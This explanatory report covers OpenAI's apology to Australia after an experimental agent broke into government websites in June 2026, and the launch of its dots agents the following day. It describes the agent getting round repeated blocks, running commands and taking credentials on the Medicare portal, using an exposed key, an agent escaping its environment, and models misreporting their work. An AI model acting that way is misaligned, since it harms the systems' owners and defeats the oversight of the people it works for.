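# OpenAI's launch of autonomous "dots" agents at DevDay 2026 and its apology to Australia

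## What happened, and in what order

Dots are AI agents made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and can keep working on a task while its owner does something else. OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its conference for software developers. Less than a day earlier, the company had published an apology to Australia because in June its experimental agents had entered Australian government websites without permission. It had also just announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model that dots run on. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again, in person, to a committee of the Australian Parliament.

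*OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the June breach as the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. Soon after apologising, OpenAI launched a product whose main attraction is that it works unsupervised, and critics objected to the timing. How much weight their objection deserves depends partly on the order and spacing of events. Both are easy to get wrong because San Francisco was 17 hours behind eastern Australia at the time, so most of these events have two dates.

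### Terms, people and bodies

An agent is an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. A chatbot asked about flights produces text, while an agent can also book the flight. Both use a model, the trained program that produces the text and chooses the actions. Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, and letting it work in a loop. It takes an action, processes the result and takes another, until it finishes or someone stops it. The jobs OpenAI has in mind for dots include scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements and debugging computer systems, according to the CBS News report *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

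The loop helps to explain the June breach. When a website refuses a request, the agent receives the refusal as one more result and may then try another route. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described roughly this in his *Press conference* (2026), the official transcript, when he said that the agent met repeated blocks and found a way around them. The "agent" he spoke of is the same system that OpenAI mostly called a "model".

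The system that entered the Medicare portal in June was an internal model, meaning one that a company uses for its own training and evaluation. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reproduced much of OpenAI's explanation, which said that the model was experimental, that OpenAI did not intend to release it, and that it lacked the full set of safeguards in the company's public products. OpenAI was giving it research questions of the sort users might ask, to make it better at finding and interpreting public information. The agent in the breach was not a dot. Dots run on a different model, GPT-6 Astra, which was already available before DevDay, as TechSpot noted in *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

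Misalignment means an AI system acts in ways its developers or users did not intend. It can happen without malice or an outside attacker. By OpenAI's account, the model in June was still looking for a figure on medicine spending when it got into the non-public part of the portal. OpenAI had set the goal but not authorised the method. A model that misreports its own work to users is also misaligned. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, lists such misreporting among the reasons OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

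DevDay is OpenAI's annual conference, where the company shows new products to people who build software on its models. The 2026 event took place at Fort Mason in San Francisco. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports more than 20 major announcements, including dots.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented dots in San Francisco and spoke to Albanese on the day the breach became public, but Kwon, the chief strategy officer, travelled to Sydney to answer for it.

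The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which Jo Briskey chairs, heard Kwon. A joint select committee has members from both houses of the Australian Parliament, which sets it up to look into a particular subject. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters story, mistakenly called it a Senate committee. Parliament had created the committee before Albanese disclosed the breach, and he then referred the incident to it.

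Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. It also runs the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website for figures on matters such as spending. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, helped with the forensic investigation.

### The timeline

- 18 June in San Francisco, 19 June in Australia. An internal OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on the Medicare statistics portal. Albanese gave the date as 18 June. Information Age, in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), worked from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages and put the entry at around 4 to 5am on Friday 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time. The two accounts agree, because 4am on the 19th in Canberra was 11am on the 18th in San Francisco.

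- July to mid-August. In July OpenAI had an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI then went back through its earlier training and evaluation runs to look for other affected organisations, and found the Australian activity. The company's own account places the discovery in mid-August. Information Age is more exact: OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August.

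- 9 September in San Francisco, 10 September in Australia. At 2.42am Australian time OpenAI emailed Services Australia, using an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message at 2.12pm the next day, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and reported it to the Signals Directorate's cyber security centre.

- 23 September in New York, 24 September in Australia. Albanese, who was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, disclosed the breach to reporters. He announced a government taskforce to review it and said he had spoken to Altman that day. His office's transcript carries the Australian date. SBS News, in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), had the story up by 7:14am on the Thursday in Australia, which was 5:14pm on the Wednesday in New York. Xinhua, in *OpenAI breach of Australian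 healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), likewise has Albanese speaking on Wednesday in New York and his deputy, Richard Marles, responding on Thursday in Canberra.

- 28 September in San Francisco, 29 September in Australia. OpenAI published its written apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), under the American date. On the same Monday it announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not met its safety standards in internal testing.

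- 29 September in San Francisco, 30 September in Australia. OpenAI held DevDay and launched dots. The company's launch post, *Introducing dots*, has the American date, as does the account by Scribner (2026), in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*.

- 6 October in Australia. Kwon appeared before the committee in Sydney and opened with an apology. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, covered the hearing under that date.

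On 10 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* that Australia would create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, as it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the agent's entry, counted in Australian dates. Its security team had a record of the incident for at least the last 29 of those days. The delay during that period is harder to excuse, because a company cannot report an incident it has not yet found. Albanese complained about both the delay and the use of a public mailbox.

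OpenAI's silence accounts for some of the three months between the breach and its public disclosure, but the last two weeks of delay came after the email and were on the Australian side. The email sat unread for about 35 hours, Services Australia then had to check that the flaw was real, and the prime minister's office heard of the matter nine days after the email arrived.

### From apology to launch in one time zone

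OpenAI's apology is dated but gives no time, so the earliest news reports are used to estimate when it was published. The first is an article from the news agency AAP, which The Queenslander ran as *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). It is time-stamped 02:22 UTC on 29 September. SBS News followed with *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) about half an hour later.

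The time of the launch is easier to establish. The software developer Simon Willison, who was in the hall, wrote in *OpenAI DevDay 2026 live blog* (2026) at 09:27 local time that the keynote would start in half an hour. That puts the start at about 17:00 UTC. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) is time-stamped 17:15 UTC.

| Event | San Francisco | UTC | Eastern Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
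| AAP report of the apology in The Queenslander | Mon 28 Sept, 19:22 | Tue 29 Sept, 02:22 | Tue 29 Sept, 12:22 |
| Report of the apology by SBS News | Mon 28 Sept, 19:54 | Tue 29 Sept, 02:54 | Tue 29 Sept, 12:54 |
| DevDay keynote starts, according to Willison | Tue 29 Sept, about 10:00 | Tue 29 Sept, about 17:00 | Wed 30 Sept, about 03:00 |
| Launch report by Bonifacic | Tue 29 Sept, 10:15 | Tue 29 Sept, 17:15 | Wed 30 Sept, 03:15 |

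The first report of the launch came 14 hours and 53 minutes after the first report of the apology. The real gap may be somewhat longer, since AAP needed time to write its story after OpenAI posted the apology. It cannot be much longer than a day, because both Australian outlets placed the apology on Tuesday, which began in eastern Australia 27 hours before the keynote. News agencies seldom hold a statement like this one for long, so the best estimate is roughly 15 hours. In San Francisco time, OpenAI apologised by Monday evening and launched dots on Tuesday morning.

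The launch came about 15 hours after the apology. An Australian headline overstated the gap as "days", an understandable mistake given the date difference between the two countries. Using the American date for the apology (28 September) and the Australian date for the launch (30 September) makes the events look two days apart. The reverse puts both on 29 September.

Kwon apologised to the committee in Sydney on 6 October 2026, a week after DevDay in September. The order may cause confusion because DevDay 2025 also fell on 6 October. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) appeared in The Straits Times at 05:41 UTC on the day of the hearing, about six and a half days after the DevDay keynote began. It was then still late on Monday evening, 5 October, in San Francisco.

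OpenAI therefore launched dots after its written apology to Australia but before the one in parliament, which it knew was coming. News outlets reporting the written apology on 29 September already said that Kwon would appear before the committee, and The Straits Times gave the date as 6 October, which OpenAI confirmed. The hearing in Sydney was already public knowledge when Altman presented dots on stage a week before it.

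## The June breach and OpenAI's written apology

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model was trying to find out how much the government pays per person for skin-condition medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. According to the explanation Gibson reproduced, OpenAI expects its models to answer such questions from published statistics, but this one had trouble finding the figure. Information Age reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national health statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service.

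The Medicare service has a public interface for requesting reports. The agent found that the server would carry out instructions sent through that interface without an account or password. The agent then read source code and technical information about the system.

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent had "scaled the fence", SBS News reported. That description fits what the agent did at the Medicare portal, but OpenAI's apology also covered three other bodies, where the agents' conduct was less clear-cut.

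### What the agents reached

OpenAI first named all four bodies in the apology. The table follows the company's descriptions in Gibson's article. The dates of notice come from Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*.

| Body | What the agents did | What they obtained | OpenAI gave notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia (Medicare statistics) | Gained non-public access, ran commands and wrote files | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | 10 September |
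| Victorian Department of Health | Queried a reporting system with an access key they found exposed | Reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics | 10 September |
| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Sent automated requests through a public crime map, which supplies credentials to browsers | System settings, job records, logs and website metadata | 18 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Used outside browsing and download services, queried chart data directly, and tried unsuccessfully to bypass access controls | Aggregate statistics that appear to have been public | 24 September |

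Medicare was the most serious of the four cases and the only one in which OpenAI reported that a model ran commands on a government server and left files there. The agent also retrieved credentials (passwords, keys or other proofs of identity), which can sometimes give access to other systems.

OpenAI said that the agents obtained no individual medical or crime records from any of the four bodies. For Medicare, the apology's summary list flatly denies access to medical records, but a longer passage says only that the review to date had found no evidence of it. The longer passage is the better one to rely on, since OpenAI was still searching its logs. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that the Australian government also found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Stone, who spoke to people inside government, adds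 that the statistics portal was separate from the systems that hold those records.

OpenAI's account of what the agent took from Medicare grew over time. In its email of 10 September, the company told Services Australia that the model had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence of access to credentials. After Albanese disclosed the breach, a spokesperson described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, in a statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). The written apology then listed credentials among what the model had retrieved.

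The change about credentials matters in practice because organisations normally replace credentials as soon as they learn they were stolen, and Services Australia had no reason to do so after the first notice. The wrong assurance stood for 19 days unless OpenAI corrected it privately or the agency found the error itself.

OpenAI said it was unclear how accessible the Victorian information should have been, because that depends on the policies of the Victorian Agency for Health Information, which runs the reporting system. The argument has some force for survey totals that the agency might have been willing to publish. It is weaker for the key, which someone had presumably exposed by mistake, because finding a key does not give permission to use it. The crime bureau's case is similar, except that the bureau's own public tool provided the credentials.

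No one has reported that the Institute of Health and Welfare lost anything, but its case suggests how OpenAI decided what to report. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, quote OpenAI as saying it did not notify the institute earlier because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That describes what the agents obtained, but they had also tried to get past access controls, and after one attempt failed, an agent moved on to Medicare. A reporting threshold based on the data obtained will miss failed break-ins, even though a failed attempt is as good a sign of misalignment as a successful one.

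### Four bodies, then five, then six

On 2 October, soon after publishing the apology, OpenAI disclosed another incident that the apology had not listed. A model had queried the Fire History service of the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service, beyond the service's intended use, and had collected summary fire statistics that were not public. OpenAI told ABC News that the results it had reviewed contained no sign of personal information. The state's Premier's Department believed this incident also happened in June.

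The fire service brought the number of bodies known by the time of Kwon's hearing on 6 October to five. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relies on Guardian reporting, counts the fire service as the sixth Australian government website to receive a notice since September. That is one more than the four bodies in the apology plus the fire service, but the two counts may also use different units, because one body can run several websites. ABC News incorrectly called the fire service the second agency. It was part of OpenAI's second round of disclosures.

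The number stood at four on 28 September, but it could keep rising because OpenAI was still searching. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the search covered 50 petabytes of data, or 50 million gigabytes, and cost more than $500,000 a day.

OpenAI reported the fire service incident faster than it had reported the Medicare case. Bot Mutiny dates the discovery to Tuesday 29 September, which was the day the apology reached Australia or, if the date is American, the day of DevDay. OpenAI reviewed the incident for 48 hours and then informed the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate. In the Medicare case, it had taken about a month to inform the government. This is an improvement, but it is only one case, and OpenAI handled it a few days before its executive was due to face questions in parliament.

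### The delay

The delay between the entry and the email was 83 days. Accounts of the breach, including Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), often put it at 84 because they count from the American date of the entry to the Australian date of the email.

Stone splits the 84 days into 54 before OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and 30 between discovery and notice. The second period was actually 29 days, which accounts for the extra day.

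OpenAI did not notice for 54 days that one of its models had run commands on a foreign government's server, which was itself a failure. The monitoring it had in June evidently did not detect the activity. OpenAI came close to conceding the failure in its apology, where it wrote that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called in staff for urgent review.

OpenAI said it waited 29 days after discovery because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a full account. It accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and it conceded again at the October hearing that it had botched the handling, The Straits Times reported. The explanation is less persuasive because the wait did not produce a full account. Services Australia received a five-paragraph email, and OpenAI could have sent a warning of that length in August. The email offered a briefing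 and supporting evidence, but its assurance about credentials turned out to be wrong.

The company was also discussing disclosure in public while it waited. In early September, Reuters reported that an OpenAI agent had broken out of its environment in the spring, which led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany. OpenAI responded that it needed to expand its practices for disclosing misalignment and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026), dated 5 September, adds that the company promised a reporting framework within weeks. By then, OpenAI's security team had known about the Medicare portal for more than three weeks, but the company had not yet told Services Australia.

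OpenAI said in the same statement that it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world. Services Australia is not a regulator, so this may well have been true, but Services Australia most needed to know about the breach because it had a server to repair. Marles also met Altman in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

Others made at least three incidents public before OpenAI did. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems five days before OpenAI confirmed its role, Reuters broke the Wikipedia story, and Albanese announced the Medicare breach. In the Medicare case, unlike the first two, OpenAI had privately notified the victim two weeks before the news came out.

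### Who in Canberra knew, and when

The events after OpenAI's email are unusually well documented because Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled the government's emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia, had requested them. Information Age reported their contents on 1 December.

Services Australia's cyber security team found the email on Friday 11 September and began checking on Monday 14 September whether the flaw was real. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" that staff were looking into a potential vulnerability. Repairs were already under way, and analysts worked on the problem overnight.

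Penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by trying to break in, helped the team confirm the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. News of the breach took another four days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Guardian reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny. That was 11 days after its staff had read an email offering a briefing. In some of the messages from this final period, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready to.

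The wording of OpenAI's email may help explain why the news moved so slowly. The company presented the matter as a "security vulnerability" in the agency's website, much as security researchers do when they report bugs to such inboxes. McDonald's phrase, "a potential vulnerability", suggests that the agency at first treated the email as that kind of report. But the email also plainly stated that an OpenAI model had already used the flaw to read files and write one, so a careful reader could have seen on the Friday that this was a break-in.

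Both sides were slow, but OpenAI took about twice as long to send the email as the Australian government took to act on it and go public. OpenAI also chose to use email although it already had access to senior people in Canberra, as Marles's meeting with Altman shows.

### What OpenAI apologised for

OpenAI opened the written apology by admitting that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" and that the company should have handled its response better. "We are sorry" follows both admissions, so OpenAI was apologising for the access as well as the handling.

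The first admission is less direct than it looks. "Accessed" is a mild verb for what happened at Medicare, where the model ran commands and retrieved credentials, though OpenAI did list those actions further down. "Authorised" could refer to permission from the Australian agencies, which alone could let anyone into the non-public parts of their systems, or to permission from OpenAI. In its detailed account of the Medicare case, OpenAI used the second sense, writing that the model took actions "that we had not authorised it to take". Kwon's opening statement to the committee was narrower still. He said the models had accessed the sites in ways they were "not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a phrase that could also describe models that had not broken into anything.

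OpenAI also called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and an emerging global challenge. The description partly fits the access itself, because the agent broke into a government server while looking up a statistic, without a hacker's usual motive. It fits OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach less well, because promptly telling an organisation that someone has been inside its server is a long-standing duty in computer security. Stone argues that OpenAI was responsible for doing so once it knew, whatever its software had been meant to do.

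### What it changed and what it promised

OpenAI reported that it had tightened network restrictions, expanded monitoring and blocked live internet access in the research environments where it trains and tests models. Models there now get web pages from a cache of previously saved copies. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI strengthened its research safeguards in response to the Hugging Face attack, so at least some of this work was not a response to Australia.

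Of these measures, the cache is the most convincing. A model that reads a saved copy of a web page has no connection to the server behind it, so it cannot send that server commands. This protection does not depend on the model's judgement. Aviv Nahum, chief executive of the security company Above Security, made a related point to Smalley and Greig when he called for strong isolation and controls independent of the agent. OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have caught the June activity is harder to assess, because the company is describing how its own system would have handled an event it did not face.

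OpenAI made its promises to Australia under a separate heading about rebuilding trust. Besides sending Kwon to the committee, it promised to give the affected agencies dedicated support and to set up an Australian taskforce. Stanciuc reports that the taskforce will consist of local experts who do not work for OpenAI. They are due to propose better rules for reporting such incidents, and ways to secure government systems, before the end of 2026. The taskforce is the most specific of the promises because it has a deadline and outsiders will write the recommendations, though that does not mean OpenAI must follow them.

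OpenAI also promised to help pay for stronger cyber defences in Australian government and industry, drawing on a global fund of US$1 billion. It had already announced the fund in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) on 3 September, 25 days before the apology and six days before it told Services Australia about the breach. The fund mainly provides subsidised access to OpenAI's own cyber security models and products, along with training, technical support and partnerships, rather than cash. Stanciuc describes Australia's part as credits, which the agencies may find useful but will spend on the products of the company whose model broke in. The Straits Times reported the commitment without giving a figure for Australia's share.

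OpenAI said it would work with Australia on practical ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour by AI systems. This largely repeated what it had said in early September after the Wikipedia story, but added Australia as a partner. OpenAI also accepted that, even under existing standards, it should have spoken up sooner.

None of the apology's four main headings concerns product releases, and Gibson, Stanciuc, Smalley and Greig, and The Straits Times reported no commitment in it to delay or limit new agents. OpenAI announced separately that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The block on live internet access applies to research environments, and OpenAI could hardly extend it to a product like dots, because tasks such as booking a flight require a live website rather than a saved copy.

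## What OpenAI launched at DevDay

In the launch post, OpenAI calls dots "always-on agents built to handle everything". Scribner calls them the company's biggest consumer bet at the conference. Several other announcements there also expanded what AI agents can do.

### How a dot works

A user creates a dot inside ChatGPT and gives it a name. The dot appears in the sidebar as a colourful, fuzzy character, and its owner talks to it in one long-running conversation instead of opening a new chat for each question. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, gives the fullest description of what happens when the owner hands over a job. It goes roughly as follows:

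1. The owner states a goal, by typing or in a voice call. The owner does not need to direct each step, and the dot may already have several other projects under way.

2. GPT-6 Astra, the model that powers dots, works out what to do, using what the dot has retained about its owner. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch post, a dot gradually learns its owner's preferences, way of thinking and expected standard of work.

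3. The dot takes actions. It can use websites through the browser on its cloud computer, and it can reach other applications through plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other companies' software. If the owner permits it, the dot can also work directly on the owner's laptop.

4. The dot can pass work to other agents. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, describes a dot that started separate ChatGPT threads and coordinated the work in them.

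5. The dot sends its owner progress updates and questions, through ChatGPT or through the workplace messaging services Slack and Microsoft Teams. The context carries over, so someone who starts a project in ChatGPT can pass it to colleagues in Slack without explaining it again.

The owner can open the dot's cloud computer at any time to see what it is doing.

OpenAI says dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps. That figure covers the whole plugin catalogue, and a typical dot can reach fewer because its owner chooses which apps to connect. A dot that can see only a calendar is of limited use and limited risk, while one with access to its owner's email, files and company Slack can read much of what the owner works on.

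The launch post also lists text messages among the ways to contact a dot, but this seems to have been premature. Capelouto (2026) reported the same day in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* that texting would come later. According to oaoage's *dots* (2026), even in December only eligible subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan could text their dots.

Unlike a chatbot, which does nothing between questions, a dot can keep working while its owner's laptop is closed, because it runs on a different computer. The difference between dots and OpenAI's earlier agents is less obvious. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) presents dots as the next step after ChatGPT Work, which already takes on long-running jobs across a user's apps and files. A dot can do such jobs too, but it stays around afterwards, and some of its assignments have no end point. *OpenAI brings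 its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a dot that is told once to watch its owner's internet bill, then flags a price rise and looks for a better deal, even if the rise comes months later.

When a dot has no task, it looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. During that time it has read-only access to the owner's connected apps, so it cannot send messages or change anything. Riley describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

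The invoice was a small favour that nobody had asked for. In the June breach, OpenAI set the goal and the agent chose a method the company had not authorised. During proactive research, a dot also chooses the goal, based on what it has learned about its owner. This is useful when the dot guesses well, but the owner cannot judge its behaviour just by comparing it with their instructions, because they may not have given any.

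OpenAI's own teams use dots to investigate bugs as soon as someone reports them in the company's Slack, and to turn new designs into working apps. One DevDay session, as OpenAI described it, followed a 2am computer outage from the first Slack message to a reviewed fix, with a persistent personal agent investigating and keeping the team informed. An agent that runs continuously is useful at that hour because the alternative is to wake an engineer or wait.

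### What testers found

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, tried a dot named Kicker. One of its jobs was to help fill out a document for an insurance broker. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that Kicker found the lease, did research on city websites, checked budget documents and then helped complete the form.

None of these steps is difficult, but together they show why a dot needs so much access. The lease and budget documents were presumably private, so Kicker could find them only because Newton had given it access to the places where he keeps them. It also needed a browser to visit the public city websites. A chatbot could have explained what the broker's questions meant, but Newton would have had to find the documents himself.

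The research on city websites also resembled what OpenAI's agent was doing in June before it ran into difficulty. Newton's test showed no sign of similar trouble, but because the search succeeded, the test doesn't show what a dot would do after a refusal. That depends on the dot's model and safeguards.

Kicker did several other jobs:

- It declined a request from a radio show that conflicted with Newton's schedule.
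- It drafted an email to a lawyer about a new company vacation policy.
- It answered questions from a bookkeeper.
- It wrote a meeting agenda, working from the transcript of a team meeting.
- It emailed Newton's speaking agent, with his permission, about a scheduling conflict.

Newton estimated that Kicker did about two hours of work for roughly 15 minutes of his own effort. His estimate came from limited testing, and he was running a small business with plenty of routine correspondence, which suits a dot well. He had also tried Town, another agent that people direct by message, and dots impressed him most. He thought both the benefits and the risks to privacy, security and safety were real.

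Shipper had a rougher time, though he came to rely on Boo, a dot he tested for several days before the launch. Boo filtered his Slack requests and emails so he could deal with the important ones without opening his inbox. While he was rescheduling a flight, it warned him that the new time clashed with a meeting request in an unread Slack message. Dots became the main way he used ChatGPT.

Shipper still found the product too buggy to recommend. Boo often dropped messages, had problems with permissions and failed to connect to the browser inside the ChatGPT app. Both Shipper and Boo were often unsure whether Boo should be working on its own computer, in the app's browser or in another ChatGPT thread that it had started. He advised waiting a week or two while OpenAI fixed the worst bugs.

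Some of these faults matter more in a dot than in a chatbot. A chatbot user sees at once that a lost message has gone unanswered, but someone who sends a dot an instruction and closes the laptop may not find out for hours that it never arrived. That is a nuisance if the message was a new task and potentially worse if it was a correction. OpenAI lets owners open a dot's computer and watch it work, but that helps less when, as with Boo, it is unclear where the work is happening.

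Newton and Shipper disagree less than their verdicts suggest. Both found a dot valuable for sorting messages and spotting scheduling conflicts, and both tried it before many ordinary users could. Neither used a dot long enough to see how it behaves after accumulating access and standing instructions for months, which is how OpenAI intends people to use it.

The analyst Benedict Evans criticized the launch video for "rather confused" messages, "childish anthropomorphism" in the design, and examples that jumped between software engineering and wedding planning. The mixture reflects uncertainty about the product. OpenAI made dots look like toys, but the people who got the most out of them at first were using them to run businesses.

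### The other announcements

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), the Japanese version of its conference recap, reports more than 20 announcements and groups them under five purposes. The table below uses similar groups, though the placement of individual items is approximate. Most of the descriptions come from Shipper and Scribner.

| Purpose | Main announcements |
|---|---|
| Agents that act on their own | Dots; specialist dots for organisations |
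| Building software | GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model; Codex in the cloud; the Decisions API; Ultrafast inference, which produces 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second |
| Customising ChatGPT | Plugin extensions, which are full apps inside ChatGPT, with a directory and automatic recommendations |
| People and AI working together | ChatGPT Space; apps for documents, spreadsheets and slides |
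| Getting more from a subscription | Use of Plus and Pro allowances in about 15 partners' apps; a $500-a-month Pro plan; a marketplace of partners' software for large customers |

Counts vary because the announcements include different kinds of things. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, writes of over 20 new products, while Scribner counts products and features together. A price plan and a faster way of running a model are hard to call products. Counting Space and its three office apps as four launches instead of one also raises the total by three, for example from 22 to 25.

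Specialist dots are the most relevant to how far agents can act. A personal dot works for one person, through that person's accounts. An employer sets up a specialist dot to do one defined job, such as procurement or invoice processing, and gives it its own identity and credentials. OpenAI tested both jobs internally. It is starting customers on small pilots, in which its engineers help define each dot's responsibilities.

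Separate credentials have a security advantage. When a personal dot sends an email or opens a file, the company's records may show only that the employee's account did so. A specialist dot has its own account, so an employer should be able to see what it did, restrict it to what the job requires and shut it off without locking an employee out. The narrow job also makes mistakes easier to recognise, since a dot that processes invoices has no reason to read personnel files. Microsoft is working with OpenAI to let customers manage specialist dots through Agent 365, Microsoft's system for controlling agents.

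Developers can now run Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the cloud, so it keeps working after they close their laptops, as dots do. They can also start or check on coding tasks from a phone. Teams can set up shared development environments, where people and AI hand work back and forth.

ChatGPT Space is a shared workspace, similar to Google Drive, where teams, ChatGPT and dots can all use the same files. It comes with OpenAI's own apps for documents, spreadsheets and slides. Shipper wrote his review in Space and liked it better than dots. He reports that a dot can do anything in a document that a person can, and that users can call on it there without going back to the chat. When a dot edits a Google document through its browser, the changes appear very slowly because Google did not build the software for agents. OpenAI's own documents do not have that lag, which gives the company a practical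 reason, as well as a commercial one, to draw users' files into Space.

The Decisions API gives the AI less autonomy. An API lets developers use a company's models in their own software. With this one, a business supplies a fixed set of outcomes, such as approving or rejecting a request, and the AI picks one in real time. The AI can still make a bad choice, but only from those outcomes. OpenAI released the API only as a preview. In Shipper's testing, it beat Jev, a rival system, on speed and accuracy in a few early trials but did worse on a broader set.

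GPT-6.1 Sol makes agents cheaper to run. *Everything OpenAI Announced At DevDay 2026, Including Its Muse Alternative* (Jewiss, 2026) describes it as an update to GPT-6 Sol. It is a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had withheld the day before. According to OpenAI, the new Sol comes close to GPT-6 Astra at coding and using a computer, for a fraction of the price. Price matters a great deal for agents because they call the model repeatedly during a single job.

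OpenAI says that plugin extensions let outside developers offer their apps inside ChatGPT to a combined 1.2 billion users. ChatGPT will recommend apps during conversations, so developers do not have to rely on people searching the directory.

Altman also hinted at future products, including hardware and a safety platform for agents similar to one Nvidia had just introduced. Dots came with their own safeguards and users could start getting them that day, but the safety platform was only a promise. In a report with the dry summary "Sure, seems safe," Bonifacic wrote that users would soon be able to control several dots.

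### Price and availability, including in Australia

At first, a person who wanted a dot on a personal account needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. OpenAI also offered dots to organisations on its Business Premium and Enterprise plans. The rollout was gradual. Two weeks after DevDay, *How to use a ChatGPT Dot when it rolls out to you* (Bonifacic, 2026) still addressed readers who were waiting for access.

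| Date in 2026 | Who could get a dot | Where |
|---|---|---|
| From 29 September | Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise customers, in stages | "Eligible markets", mostly or entirely outside the European Union |
| November | Some Plus subscribers, as a test | Not specified |
| From 2 December | Plus, Pro, Business Standard, Business Premium and Enterprise customers | Worldwide, including the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland |

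ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, so the lowest price for access to a dot fell by four fifths in 64 days. OpenAI has temporarily raised subscribers' usage limits for dots, oaoage reports, but tasks started in Codex or ChatGPT Work count against the plan's allowance at the normal rate.

Enterprise customers do not yet pay extra for dots. OpenAI postponed the charge from 18 November to 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026). Dots have been on by default for these customers since 2 December, so an organisation that does not want its staff to use them has to switch them off.

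Competition helps explain the speed of the expansion. Meta had released Muse, its personal agent, in the United States on 8 September, three weeks before DevDay, and most uses of it are free. Anthropic followed with a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) notes that OpenAI reached European consumers before either rival by opening dots there in December. Altman told reporters at DevDay to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday".

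It is unclear whether Australia was one of the eligible markets on launch day, because Faisal describes the early markets only as a selection outside the European Union. In its December announcement, OpenAI said it was extending dots across its plans in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, and then described dots as available globally. If those were the only places still missing, Pro subscribers in Australia already had access before 2 December. They may have got it at some point in the two months after launch, or at launch itself, in which case OpenAI began selling Australians an autonomous agent within a day of apologising to their country for what its agents had done there.

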